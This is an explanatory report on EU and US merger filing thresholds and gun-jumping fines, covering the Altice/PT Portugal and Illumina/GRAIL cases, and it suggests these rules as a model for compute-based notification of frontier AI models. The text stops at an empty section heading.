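# Merger Filing Thresholds and Gun-Jumping Fines as a Model for AI Notification

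## How merger notification works in the EU and the United States

Merger control is government review of mergers and acquisitions for harm to competition, usually before the companies complete them. In the European Union and the United States, companies must report any deal above a set size, wait while officials review it, and pay a fine if they skip either step. Similar rules might also work for powerful AI models, with developers required to report any model above a certain size and hold it back until someone had examined it. The United States has run such a system for mergers since 1976, and many of the questions its officials and courts have argued about would come up again with AI, such as which number should trigger the duty to report and who has to calculate it.

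### Why the review comes first

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, but for about sixty years US companies could close a deal without reporting it first and defend it afterwards. *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), reports enforcers' complaints that consumers suffered while lawsuits dragged on, and that breaking up a completed merger was expensive and often impractical. Representative Peter Rodino compared it to "trying to unscramble an omelet", a remark quoted by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, in its history of the reform that introduced merger notification.

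Everybody cited the case of El Paso Natural Gas, the only company supplying gas to California. Pacific Northwest Pipeline wanted to sell there too, so El Paso bought it. The Justice Department, the other antitrust agency, sued. According to Baer (1996), then head of the FTC's competition bureau, it took seven years for the Supreme Court to rule against El Paso and order a sale "without delay", and the sale took ten more. By one estimate, El Paso made $10 million for every year it kept the company.

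Baer's figures suggest that El Paso was an extreme case of a common problem. Between 1956 and 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but asked courts to halt only 50 of them while the cases were pending. It won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly that period, but the wins often achieved little. Professor Elzinga, who studied what happened afterwards, rated the remedy "unsuccessful" or "deficient" in 90% of his cases. Only four came out well, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before it closed. Baer was defending his own agency's programme, and four successes are too few to prove much about timing. But a House of Representatives report also described how, during litigation, the buyer sells or replaces the target's assets, moves or dismisses its staff and merges its technology into its own, until no independent company remains to restore.

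In 1969 the FTC began to require large companies (those with at least $250 million in assets or sales) to report their bigger acquisitions sixty days in advance, but it had no power to make them wait. Companies therefore had no reason to hand over information quickly, and they could close a deal while the agency was still reviewing it. The FTC dropped the sixty-day requirement in 1974. Two years later Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, which combined a duty to report with a mandatory waiting period.

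Baer contrasted El Paso with a 1995 gas deal. Questar, the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, planned to buy half of Kern River, its one possible competitor. The FTC investigated before closing, found that the mere prospect of competition was already lowering prices, and authorised a lawsuit. The companies dropped the deal, ending the matter within months.

The US system also receives far more filings than the roughly 150 a year expected in 1976, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) gives a preliminary count of 2,555 for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, though these counts tend to shrink a little when the agencies finalise them. Even so, CRS estimates that only 15 to 20% of American deals are large enough to report.

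### The filing thresholds

Article 1 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), usually known as the EU Merger Regulation, sets two alternative tests based on turnover, meaning annual revenue from sales. A deal that meets either test goes to the European Commission.

| What counts | Main test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover of all the companies together | More than €5 billion | More than €2.5 billion |
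| EU turnover of each of at least two companies | More than €250 million | More than €100 million |
| Turnover in each of at least three member states | No requirement | More than €100 million for all the companies together, and more than €25 million for each of at least two of them |

The one exception is that a deal stays with the national authority if every company involved makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

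The buyer counts the sales of its whole corporate group, while the target counts only its own sales and those of its subsidiaries, not those of the parent that is selling it. Sales generally count in the country where the customer is. The figures come from the last year with audited accounts, so the companies can normally look them up. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide whose EU chapter comes from the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, gives the same euro amounts in July 2026 that the Council adopted in 2004. Because the thresholds don't adjust automatically, twenty-two years of inflation have lowered them in real terms.

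In the United States, whether companies must file depends first on the value of what the buyer would hold in the target after the deal closes, including any shares it already owned. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives the 2026 thresholds, which took effect on 17 February. The companies need not file if that value is $133.9 million or less. Above $535.5 million, they must file regardless of their size, unless one of the Act's exemptions applies, such as the one for passive investors buying no more than 10% of a company's voting shares.

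For deals between those two amounts, notification also depends on the size of the companies. Under this size-of-person test, one side must have at least $267.8 million in annual sales or total assets, and the other at least $26.8 million. When a large company buys a small one that does not manufacture anything, such as a technology start-up, only the small company's assets count towards the $26.8 million, not its sales.

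These numbers look odd because the FTC adjusts them every year. Congress wrote $50 million and $200 million into the statute, and the FTC revises both in line with gross national product, a measure of the country's total income. In 2025 the lower figure was $126.4 million. *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026), a client note from the law firm Foley, notes that a company checking whether it should have reported an old deal has to look up the threshold for that year.

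### The European procedure

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer files alone. Companies that merge outright, or that take joint control of a business, file together. Companies can file once they have signed an agreement or can show that they seriously intend to. Filing is free. There is no deadline, because a company that delays filing only delays its own deal.

Most of the work happens before the official review begins. Companies usually send the Commission a draft and answer questions about it first, because the Commission can reject an incomplete form and its review period begins only once the form is complete. This stage has no legal time limit. Chambers describes it as lasting perhaps a week or two in simple cases and many months in difficult ones. The full form is often more than 100 pages long and sometimes more than 1,000.

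Meanwhile, the standstill bars the companies from putting the deal into effect until the Commission has cleared it. The Regulation allows a public takeover bid to go ahead if the buyer notifies the Commission without delay and does not use the voting rights it acquires. The Commission can also waive the standstill on request. It rarely does, and when it does, the reason is typically that the target might otherwise go bankrupt.

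The formal review opens with Phase I, which lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies (selling a factory, for example) or a member state asks to take over the case. During this time the Commission announces that it has received the notification and asks customers and competitors for their views. By the end it must clear the deal, with or without conditions, find that the Regulation does not apply, or open an in-depth investigation because it has "serious doubts". About 3% of all notifications have led to an in-depth review. In 2025, just over 90% of the deals that the Commission approved in Phase I went through a simplified procedure with a shorter form.

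The in-depth review, Phase II, lasts 90 working days. This rises to 105 if the companies offer remedies late, and the review can be extended by up to 20 more days if the companies ask or agree. The maximum is therefore 125 working days, or about six months, although the Commission can suspend the deadline when a company fails to supply information. If the Commission still has concerns, it sends the companies a written statement of objections, usually around day 40, and must then let them see the evidence. At the end it clears the deal, clears it with conditions or prohibits it.

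A Commission that misses its deadline loses the case. Under Article 10(6) the deal then counts as cleared.

### The American procedure

In the United States, the buyer and the target each file with both agencies, which then decide which of them will investigate. The buyer pays a fee of $35,000 to $2.46 million, depending on the size of the deal. The agencies generally may not reveal that a filing exists.

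The waiting period is normally 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to shareholders, and the agencies can end it early. For 92% of filings, the agencies open no investigation and make no further request, and the companies usually close the deal when the waiting period ends.

For the rest, the reviewing agency issues a "second request", a demand for more documents and data. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied, so a slow answer delays the deal. Baer thought this was one of the Act's best features because the agencies had rarely seen such cooperation once a deal had closed. Companies often agree to give the agency extra time, which can make the wait longer. Robinson describes a recent case in which the FTC sued on 2 December 2026 to block Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst, two months after both companies had certified that they had answered their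 second requests. The Justice Department now also offers a narrower, "targeted" second request. In Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, lawyers at the firm Paul Weiss interpret this as a friendly signal to business.

Unlike the Commission, American agencies cannot prohibit a merger on their own. They can negotiate a settlement or ask a federal court for an injunction. They also do not issue clearances as the Commission does. When the waiting period ends, the companies may close the deal, but the government can still sue them later, though it rarely does. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which contains the HSR Act, explicitly provides that an agency's failure to act does not bar a later case.

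The FTC and business groups are still disputing how much information the agencies may require in a merger filing. In 2024 the FTC adopted a longer form, which by its own estimate raised the average preparation time from 37 hours to 68. Business groups sued, and in February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the form. The HSR Act allows the FTC to require what is "necessary and appropriate", which, according to CRS, the court interpreted to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. The FTC could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the old form had missed and the new one would have caught. And since 92% of filings raise no concern, the new form would impose costs on nearly every company to find a small minority of harmful mergers. The FTC appealed. Opponents could make the same argument against any notification scheme that covers many harmless cases to find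 a few harmful ones.

### Three different offences

A company can break these rules by not filing, by closing the deal too early, or by filing wrong information. Article 14 of the EU Merger Regulation deals with each separately.

Companies commit the offence of failing to notify if they put a deal into effect without telling the Commission. They breach the standstill if they put it into effect before clearance, whether or not they have filed. A company that closes without filing therefore commits both offences, while one that files on time but starts running the target during the review commits only the second. Lawyers call both offences gun-jumping, for which the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover.

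Companies have to prepare for a merger, so it is not always obvious when a deal has taken effect. In a 2018 case about Ernst & Young's takeover of KPMG's Danish business, the EU Court of Justice held that the standstill covers steps that contribute to a lasting change of control. The target did not breach the standstill by cancelling a contract with its old network, even if the merger was the only reason for cancelling and the cancellation was irreversible.

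Giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, in the notification or in later answers, is a lesser offence, with a maximum fine of 1% of turnover. The Commission fined Facebook for this in 2017 over its purchase of WhatsApp. It later fined General Electric and the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich for not fully disclosing products or capabilities that were still in development. The Commission can also withdraw a clearance that was based on wrong information, though it has done so only once.

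The American statute has a single penalty clause, which covers any failure to comply by companies, officers or directors. In January 2026, the maximum penalty was $53,088 for each day of violation. An incomplete filing can also delay the merger, because the waiting period does not start until the companies complete the filing or explain in writing what is missing and why.

### Who has to work it out

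Merging companies must work out for themselves whether their deal is over the threshold, and the authorities may not know the deal exists until it is filed. Foley warns clients that the rules are highly technical and that a mistake can be costly. In the EU, companies can be fined for a careless mistake, since Article 14 covers negligence as well as intent.

In a hypothetical case, a large American software company has worldwide sales of €40 billion, including €9 billion in the EU. It agrees to pay $2 billion for a start-up with promising technology and hardly any customers. The start-up's sales last year were €12 million, including €3 million in the EU.

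The deal is not reportable to the Commission. The main test requires combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, which the companies far exceed. But it also requires two companies to each have more than €250 million in EU turnover, and the start-up has €3 million. The alternative test is also not met, because it requires two companies to each have more than €100 million in EU turnover. A price of $20 billion would not change the result, because neither test depends on price.

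In the United States, the $2 billion price alone requires both companies to file, because above $535.5 million the start-up's tiny revenue is irrelevant. The buyer pays a $440,000 fee, and the 30-day waiting period begins. If the price had been $400 million, the lawyers would also have had to check the start-up's balance sheet. With $100 million of investors' money in the bank, the start-up would meet the size-of-person test on its assets. If it had only $10 million in total assets, it would not meet the test, and the companies could close the deal without filing.

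So the same purchase may be reviewed in the United States but escape review in the EU. Some EU countries, however, have a call-in power, which lets the national authority demand notification of a deal below its usual threshold, and national authorities have sometimes called in a deal and then referred it to the Commission. Chambers thinks that this closes the gap but means companies can no longer be sure from the thresholds alone that a deal will avoid review in Europe. That is a real loss for buyers of young technology companies, since certainty is the main benefit of a fixed threshold.

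### Training compute and frontier models

For AI models, the closest equivalent to turnover or deal value is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability of its time, but capability is hard to define in law, so legislators often use an amount of training compute instead. Some AI laws already use compute as a filing threshold. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers to notify the Commission of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros).

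## Altice and PT Portugal: one deal, two fines

A filing threshold has little effect unless companies above it file and then wait for clearance. In April 2018 the European Commission fined Altice, a cable and telecommunications group based in the Netherlands, €124.5 million for taking control of a Portuguese company, PT Portugal, before receiving clearance. Some of the conduct came before Altice had filed. The law firm memo *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (Davis Polk, 2018) calls this the largest gun-jumping fine any regulator had imposed. Altice also held the previous record, an €80 million fine from the French competition authority in 2016 over a different deal. In a statement printed in *Altice to appeal EC's fine for PT deal* (Advanced Television, 2018), Altice insisted that the two cases had nothing in common, since in France it had agreed not to contest the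 allegations.

Altice contacted the Commission before signing, filed the deal, offered remedies and took ownership of the shares only after clearance. The Commission still fined it twice, once for failing to notify in time and once for breaching the standstill. The EU courts spent five years deciding whether the Commission could impose both fines.

### From first contact to clearance

The chronology comes from the European Commission's fining decision in *Case M.7993* (2018) and the Court of Justice of the EU's final judgment in *Altice Group Lux Sàrl c Commission européenne* (2023).

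On 31 October 2014, Altice told the Commission that it planned to buy PT Portugal. On 9 December it signed an agreement to buy the company for €7.4 billion from Oi, a Brazilian telecoms operator, and three days later it asked the Commission to assign a team to the case. Altice already owned two of PT Portugal's competitors, Cabovisão and ONI, and in January 2015 it offered to sell them. On 3 February it sent the Commission a draft filing with the purchase agreement attached. It formally notified the deal on 25 February.

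The Commission had serious doubts about the deal's effect on several Portuguese markets, including broadband and pay TV, but cleared it on 20 April on condition that Altice sell both subsidiaries. Altice announced on 2 June that it had completed the purchase.

On 26 February, the day after the filing, the newspaper *Diário Económico* reported that Altice's executives were at PT Portugal. A week before it cleared the deal, the Commission asked Altice what the two companies had discussed during these visits. It later demanded the complete mailboxes of several employees, and it opened a formal investigation in March 2016.

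### The veto rights

A buyer has good reason to worry about what the seller will do with a business between signing and closing, so purchase agreements usually require the seller to run the business normally and to ask the buyer before making major changes. The Commission calls such clauses "common and appropriate", as long as they go no further than necessary to preserve the target's value.

Altice's clauses went much further. PT Portugal needed Altice's written consent to appoint any director or officer, or to change their contracts. It also needed consent to change its pricing policy or standard prices, and to sign, amend or end a wide range of contracts. The agreement exempted price changes in the annual budget, but the budget contained no specific prices, so the exemption had no effect.

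Whether a contract needed Altice's consent depended on its value. The public version of the decision leaves out the amounts but describes how the companies arrived at them. Altice pushed for low limits, while Oi wanted much higher ones in line with PT Portugal's own practice and called Altice's figures "very burdensome". They settled on limits stricter than PT Portugal's internal approval rules, and some of the limits fell further after a month. The clauses also covered types of contract that a telecoms company signs routinely, such as those for handsets, SIM cards and network equipment.

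Altice argued that it faced unusual risks. A financial scandal had affected both Oi and PT Portugal, money had leaked from PT Portugal to related companies in the past, and Oi might favour its Brazilian business. The Commission replied that other clauses, to which it did not object, already dealt with these risks by restricting dividends, dealings with Oi's affiliates and the settlement of lawsuits. This is a good answer because none of the risks explains why Altice needed a say in what PT Portugal charged its customers.

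Altice also argued that it had only a right to be consulted. It said it had refused consent just three times, each time temporarily, and that if Oi had ignored a refusal, PT Portugal's decision would still have been valid and Altice could only have claimed compensation. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument because Oi had a contractual duty to obtain consent and would have owed compensation if it did not. That was enough to give Altice the possibility of decisive influence, so the Commission did not have to show how often Altice had used that influence.

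### Seven interventions and a flow of information

However, the Commission identified seven cases in which Altice did use its influence, including a mobile phone promotion, the renewal of a contract with the television channel Porto Canal, a video-on-demand contract and the choice of a radio equipment supplier for the mobile network.

The European Commission's decision documents the promotion best. In January 2015, PT Portugal was planning to offer discounts to customers who switched from prepaid to monthly contracts, and it emailed the plan, including the proposed tariffs, to Altice's chief executive. After a conference call on 20 January, Altice's chief operating officer wrote back, "you have a go for the new campaign to test during 3 weeks". He set a target of up to 100,000 switches a quarter, compared with 75,000 to 80,000 before, and a limit on how far average revenue per customer could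 fall. He also asked to see the advertisement and wrote that they would later "decide if we continue with it or if we stop it". The campaign started on 28 January, four weeks before Altice filed.

Altice said PT Portugal had informed it as a courtesy, after the board had approved the campaign. But the Commission dates the board's approval to 22 January, two days after Altice's go-ahead. The budget was also too small to require Altice's consent under the agreement, so PT Portugal was asking for permission it did not contractually need. Altice's better point was that neither of its Portuguese subsidiaries sold mobile services, so it was not competing with PT Portugal in that market. The Commission replied that the standstill applies whether or not the buyer and the target compete.

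Meanwhile PT Portugal was sending Altice detailed financial data, weekly performance figures and information about future prices. Companies that need to share such information before closing often set up a "clean team", a small group who do not work on day-to-day business and are bound by strict confidentiality rules. Altice and PT Portugal had no such safeguards, and Altice's managers could use the information as they liked. If the deal had collapsed, Altice would still have owned two competitors and known PT Portugal's plans. The Commission considered that restoring the earlier state of competition would have been difficult, perhaps impossible.

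### What counts as implementation

Article 4(1) of the EU Merger Regulation requires companies to notify a covered deal before implementing it. Article 7(1), the standstill, bars them from implementing it until the Commission clears it, but neither article defines implementation.

In Altice's view, a deal was implemented when the shares were transferred. Oi owned PT Portugal until after the clearance, so on that view the Commission would have had nothing to undo if it had prohibited the deal.

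The Court of Justice instead applied the test from its *Ernst & Young* judgment, delivered in May 2018, five weeks after the Commission fined Altice. Under that test, any step that contributes to a lasting change of control counts as implementing the merger. Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business through shares, a contract or other means. Partial implementation counts too, because otherwise companies could carry out a forbidden merger in a series of small steps. In *Ernst & Young*, KPMG's Danish firm had stayed within the rules because cancelling its network contract gave Ernst & Young no control over it.

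Altice tried to use the same judgment in its defence. In *Ernst & Young* the Court had said that transactions not necessary to achieve a change of control fall outside Article 7, even if they accompany a merger. Altice's veto rights lasted less than five months, and it did not need them to acquire the shares. The Court answered that only the change of control has to be lasting, so a temporary step can contribute to it. It added that the passage about necessity concerned the separate question of when several linked transactions form a single merger.

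That second answer is hard to reconcile with the wording of the 2018 judgment, and a company reading it at the time could have taken Altice's view. But if Altice were right, a buyer could run a competitor for months as long as it acquired the shares last, and the standstill would protect very little. A standstill for AI models would need a similar definition, since developers can use a model internally or offer it to selected customers well before releasing it to the public.

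Altice also denied negligence, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission had never before treated such clauses as implementation when no shares had changed hands. The Court said that a careful company unsure what the rules mean should ask the Commission, and that the lower court had already found that Altice knew of the risk.

### Does the second fine punish the same act twice?

Altice's main legal argument concerned the history of the two duties. Advocate General Collins, an independent adviser to the Court, explains in his opinion *Altice Group Lux v Commission* (2023) how they worked under the previous Merger Regulation of 1989. Companies had to notify a deal within one week of signing, so a company could miss the deadline without having implemented anything. The fine for late notification was small, between 1,000 and 50,000 European Currency Units (the forerunner of the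 euro), while the fine for breaching the standstill could reach 10% of turnover.

In 2004 the Council removed the one-week deadline and raised the maximum fine for failing to notify to 10% of turnover. Since then, the only way to break the duty to notify has been to implement a deal without filing it, which also breaches the standstill. Altice called the separate notification offence a relic of the old rules. It submitted legal opinions on the criminal law of five countries to show that a court should not punish the same conduct twice to protect the same interest. It suggested that the Commission could impose a single fine for breaching the standstill and make it larger if the company had also failed to file.

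The Court had already rejected much of this in March 2020, when it upheld two fines on the salmon producer Marine Harvest. It reasoned that the duties have separate aims. Article 4(1) requires companies to notify a deal before implementing it, and they breach it at the moment they implement the deal without having filed. Article 7(1) bars them from implementing the deal before clearance, and that breach continues until the deal is cleared. If the Commission could only fine companies for breaching this standstill, it could never penalise the failure to notify separately.

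Marine Harvest had not challenged the legality of the articles, and Altice argued that this made the precedent irrelevant. The Court applied it anyway because the reasoning about separate aims applied to both challenges. Collins had advised the same result. He said the two fines are meant to ensure that mergers do not go undetected and that the authorities do not have to undo harmful ones.

This is persuasive as a description of the rules. An authority cannot review a deal it never hears of, whereas a company that files and then starts too early has at least given officials the chance to look. Yet under Altice's alternative, the Commission could also have treated the two cases differently by adjusting the size of a single fine, and the Court did not really explain why that would deter companies less. The practical effect of separate fines is a higher maximum. Each fine has its own cap of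 10% of turnover, so a company that commits both offences could in theory pay 20%, but Altice's fines were far below even one cap.

The reasoning also fits Altice's conduct poorly. The Commission knew about the deal more than five weeks before the companies signed, so there was no risk that it would go undetected. The veto rights took effect as soon as Altice signed, so it breached both the notification duty and the standstill that day. It could have avoided the notification offence only by filing before it signed, which the Regulation allows, or by leaving the veto rights out of the agreement. Altice's second fine therefore came close to being an additional penalty for the first offence, and the courts partly corrected this when they reduced it.

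### How the Commission and the courts set the amounts

Article 14(2) caps fines at 10% of worldwide turnover, and Article 14(3) requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount. The Commission has no guidelines on how to turn these factors into an amount. The Court held that the Commission must explain clearly which factors it took into account but need not show its calculations.

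The Commission judged both of Altice's offences serious by nature, because prior review depends on companies notifying deals and waiting for clearance. In assessing gravity, it also found that Altice had been at least negligent and that the deal had raised serious doubts about competition. It treated the failure to notify as instantaneous and found that the breach of the standstill had lasted four months and eleven days, from signing to clearance. It fined Altice €62.25 million for each offence.

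Altice appealed to the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. In September 2021 that court upheld the findings but cut the notification fine by 10%, or €6.22 million, because Altice had approached the Commission on its own initiative (Cherki, *General Court of EU dismisses Altice's appeal against financial penalties*).

Altice then appealed to the Court of Justice of the EU and lost on every point except the equal fines. The Commission had recognised that the two offences differed in duration but had not explained why they deserved the same amount. The General Court had excused this, reasoning that an instantaneous offence, which has no duration, cannot be compared with a continuous one. In November 2023 the Court of Justice held that this reasoning did not answer Altice's complaint. It annulled the notification fine and set a new one itself.

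| Decision | Failure to notify | Breach of the standstill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2018 | €62,250,000 | €62,250,000 | €124,500,000 |
| General Court, September 2021 | €56,025,000 | €62,250,000 | €118,275,000 |
| Court of Justice, November 2023 | €52,912,500 | €62,250,000 | €115,162,500 |

Law firms give different figures for the last reduction. Cleary Gottlieb's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altices Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023) puts it at about €10 million, and White & Case's *Gun-jumping in M&A* at €3.1 million. The first figure is measured from the Commission's original fine (an exact difference of €9,337,500), and the second from the General Court's figure (€3,112,500).

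Altice had asked for a much larger reduction. It divided the standstill fine by the number of days the breach lasted and argued that a one-day offence should carry a fine of no more than €450,000. The Commission objected that an instantaneous offence has no duration and that such a small fine would deter nobody. The Court did not adopt Altice's method, and it did not show how it calculated its own figure. That figure is exactly 15% below the Commission's, which suggests that the Court took the General Court's 10% discount and added another 5% for duration. It also ruled that the Commission may impose equal fines for the two offences in other cases if it gives adequate reasons.

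The two fines totaled €115 million, about 1.6% of the price of PT Portugal, or roughly seventeen days of its 2014 revenue. The Court noted that the total was less than 0.5% of Altice's 2017 turnover. Altice's turnover must therefore have been above €23 billion and the cap on each fine above €2.3 billion, so each fine was less than 3% of the maximum.

The Court considered the new amount "sufficiently dissuasive" (as translated in Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter*). Nobody has estimated what Altice gained from taking control early, so it is hard to know whether the Court was right. A large buyer could treat 1.6% of the price as another transaction cost, although Altice also had to hand over its managers' emails and fight the case for years. The Commission can impose much larger fines. In 2023 it fined the gene-sequencing company Illumina €432 million, though it later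 had to withdraw the fine.

### Vivendi and XXXLutz

The Commission is now testing how far the *Altice* reasoning extends. Vivendi, a French media group, notified its purchase of the publisher and broadcaster Lagardère in October 2022. The Commission cleared the deal in June 2023 on condition that Vivendi sell some businesses. Paul, Weiss' *EU General Court confirms antitrust information gathering powers* dates the start of the gun-jumping investigation into the deal to 25 July 2023, less than seven weeks after clearance.

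Two years later the Commission sent Vivendi formal charges. According to its *Commission sends Statement of Objections to Vivendi*, it suspects the company of breaching the duty to notify, the standstill and the conditions attached to the clearance. In Altice's case the Commission could point to veto rights in a written contract, but here it is also looking at informal influence. Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds European Commission sweeping demand for messages in Vivendi* (2026) notes that editorial decisions, programme scheduling and hiring all appear to be under scrutiny. What counts as decisive influence depends on the industry. A say over what journalists publish may matter as much at a media company as a say over prices does at a telecoms company.

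Informal influence is harder to prove, and much of the litigation so far has been about evidence. Vivendi and Lagardère challenged the Commission's demands for internal documents and messages, which could include personal information and material about journalists' sources. The General Court dismissed their actions on 3 June 2026, and Vivendi said it would appeal.

Vivendi rejects the charges and defended itself at a closed hearing in December 2025. The Star's *Vivendi in last ditch effort to avert EU fine* (2025) reported that a decision was expected in 2026. In July 2026, the Commission sent a second set of charges with what it called "new significant evidence". *Vivendi gets fresh EU charges in Lagardère gun-jumping probe* (Comte, Hirst and Boyce, 2026) reports that the allegations remained largely the same. Three years into the investigation, the Commission had still not decided whether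 to fine Vivendi. Euronext's *Vivendi hit with additional EU antitrust charges over Lagardere deal* (2026) notes that the company could ask for another hearing before a decision.

On 10 July 2026, a week after the new Vivendi charges, the Commission opened an investigation into the furniture retailer XXXLutz and its planned purchase of a competitor, Porta. The companies had announced the deal in January 2025. Carpet Magazine's *EU Investigates XXXLutz-Porta Takeover* (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that the deal is large enough for EU review and that the companies should have notified the Commission after announcing it. Crofts's *XXXLutz faces EU gun-jumping probe over Porta deal* (2026) reports that the Commission suspects XXXLutz of "moving ahead" with the purchase without seeking approval.

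The Commission has not yet established any breach. If it does, the case for a separate notification fine will be stronger than it was against Altice, which had told the Commission about its deal before signing.

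## Illumina and GRAIL: a €432 million fine withdrawn for lack of jurisdiction

Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, denied that the European Commission could review its purchase of GRAIL, a start-up developing blood tests for cancer. Altice, by contrast, had accepted the Commission's right to review its purchase of PT Portugal, and argued about what it had done and the size of its fine. Illumina closed the GRAIL deal during the review, and in July 2023 the Commission fined it €432 million, more than three times Altice's original fine. The Commission withdrew the fine fourteen months later because the Court of Justice had ruled that it had no jurisdiction to review the deal.

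### An $8 billion deal below every European threshold

Illumina spun out GRAIL in 2016 to develop a single test for many kinds of cancer using Illumina's sequencing technology (Proffitt, 2023, *European Commission Levies Record Fines on Illumina, GRAIL Merger*). It signed an agreement to buy GRAIL back for $8 billion on 20 September 2020, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *Procedures in Illumina/GRAIL* (2022).

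The deal was large, but both EU tests count only turnover, not price. GRAIL had no turnover in the EU or anywhere else, according to *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the final judgment. The deal therefore did not meet the EU's thresholds, and it did not reach any national threshold in Europe either.

### Six countries refer the deal

The Commission received a complaint about the deal but could not open a case on its own. However, Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation allows a member state to ask the Commission to examine a deal below the EU thresholds if the deal affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition in that state. The Commission invited the national authorities to make such requests. France did, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined it, according to the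 French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024).

None of the six countries that referred the deal to the Commission could have reviewed it under their own laws, because it fell below their merger thresholds.

Article 22 was originally meant, in 1989, to help countries that had no merger control of their own, according to Better Regulation's *Illumina/Grail*. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright dates the Commission's guidance on its new policy to 26 March 2021, six months after Illumina had signed. On 19 April the Commission accepted all six requests. Cleary Gottlieb's *Illumina/GRAIL* describes the case as the first in which the Commission reviewed, and later blocked, a deal below both the EU thresholds and those of the referring countries.

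### Closing in the middle of the review

The Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 22 July 2021. On 18 August, Illumina announced that it had completed the purchase. It had paid GRAIL's shareholders, and GRAIL had merged with two of Illumina's subsidiaries. In the Altice case, the Commission had to argue from veto rights and emails that the buyer had taken control early, whereas Illumina announced publicly that it had done so. A client note on JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' articles, calls this the only time that companies have deliberately completed a deal during a Commission review.

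Illumina took steps to keep GRAIL separate from the rest of its business, and in October 2021 the Commission made separation compulsory while it finished its review. Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, said in the press release on that order (European Commission, *Mergers*, 2021) that the companies had put the effectiveness of advance merger review at risk. On 6 September 2022, the Commission prohibited the deal, more than a year after it closed. It argued that the merger would stifle innovation and reduce choice in the emerging market for blood tests that detect cancer early.

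The Commission imposed the fines on 12 July 2023. According to its press release, reprinted as Risk & Compliance's *Illumina and GRAIL fined for implementing their acquisition without prior merger control* (2023), the Commission found that Illumina had "strategically weighed up" the risk of a gun-jumping fine against the risk of owing a high break-up fee if it failed to take over GRAIL. Illumina had also considered what it might earn by closing early, even if it later had to sell GRAIL.

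JD Supra's note puts the break-up fee at $300 million. The fine was larger, so avoiding the fee cannot by itself explain Illumina's decision to close the deal before clearance. Presumably Illumina also expected a smaller fine, good profits from GRAIL or a win in court.

The €432 million fine was the legal maximum, 10% of Illumina's turnover. The Commission wrote that, after giving Illumina credit for keeping GRAIL separate, it set this amount because of the statutory limit, which suggests that the fine would have been higher without the limit. The fine was still only about 6% of GRAIL's price. Because the cap depends on turnover and not on the value of the deal, it deters least when a medium-sized company makes a very large purchase.

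The Commission fined GRAIL a symbolic €1,000 because it had never before fined a target company for gun-jumping, though it said GRAIL knew about the standstill and had actively helped to complete the deal. Illumina, quoted by Proffitt, called its fine "unlawful, inappropriate and disproportionate". It also said it had expected the fine and had been setting money aside for it over the previous year.

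### Killer acquisitions against a predictable threshold

The Commission had adopted its new policy because of "killer acquisitions", which Cuatrecasas' *Illumina/Grail case* defines as purchases that aim to neutralise or eliminate a small company seen as a possible future competitor. Economists have documented some in the drug industry. The target may have a valuable product in development but no revenue yet, so a turnover test is likely to miss it when a large rival has most reason to buy it.

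Illumina had created GRAIL, and the Commission's stated objection concerned innovation and choice across the whole market for such tests, not Illumina shutting GRAIL down. The case is therefore not a textbook example, but the gap in the rules was the same. It is odd to ignore a merger that could shape a new market for years just because the target had no sales last year.

The simplest remedy would have been a lower threshold, which the Commission has traditionally opposed. As McNelis, Crofts and Hirst (2024) describe its view in *Illumina's EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers' rights*, a lower threshold would cover a great many deals to catch an occasional small one of concern. With Article 22, the Commission could instead review only the few deals that worried it. It admitted this solution was "imperfect" but considered it the least burdensome one available.

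In July 2022 the General Court agreed that Article 22 let countries refer deals below their own thresholds, and it rejected Illumina's argument that this made merger control unpredictable. According to Macfarlanes' *Illumina/Grail*, the court reasoned that the Commission had acted transparently and in line with its earlier practice and guidance. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, since the guidance on the new policy came out half a year after Illumina had signed the deal.

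Illumina's case was about whether companies can know in advance if their merger will be reviewed, and Advocate General Emiliou, who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal in 2024, took its side. Morrison Foerster's *Illumina Grail* quotes his warning that the Commission had gained the power to review almost any merger in the world, whatever its value and wherever the companies did business, even long after it had closed. A&O Shearman's *European Court of Justice frustrates European Commission's push to review below-threshold mergers* quotes his point that companies would have to tell 30 national authorities about a merger that none of them required anyone to report, just to be certain that nobody would refer it. The competition law scholar Anna Tzanaki makes a related argument that ad hoc referrals could wear away the fixed thresholds until the exception overrode the rule.

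The Commission probably meant to use the power sparingly, but companies signing a deal cannot rely on an authority's restraint. They need to know before they sign whether the deal will be reviewed, because that determines when they can close, what they promise the seller and who pays if the deal fails.

### The Court's reasoning

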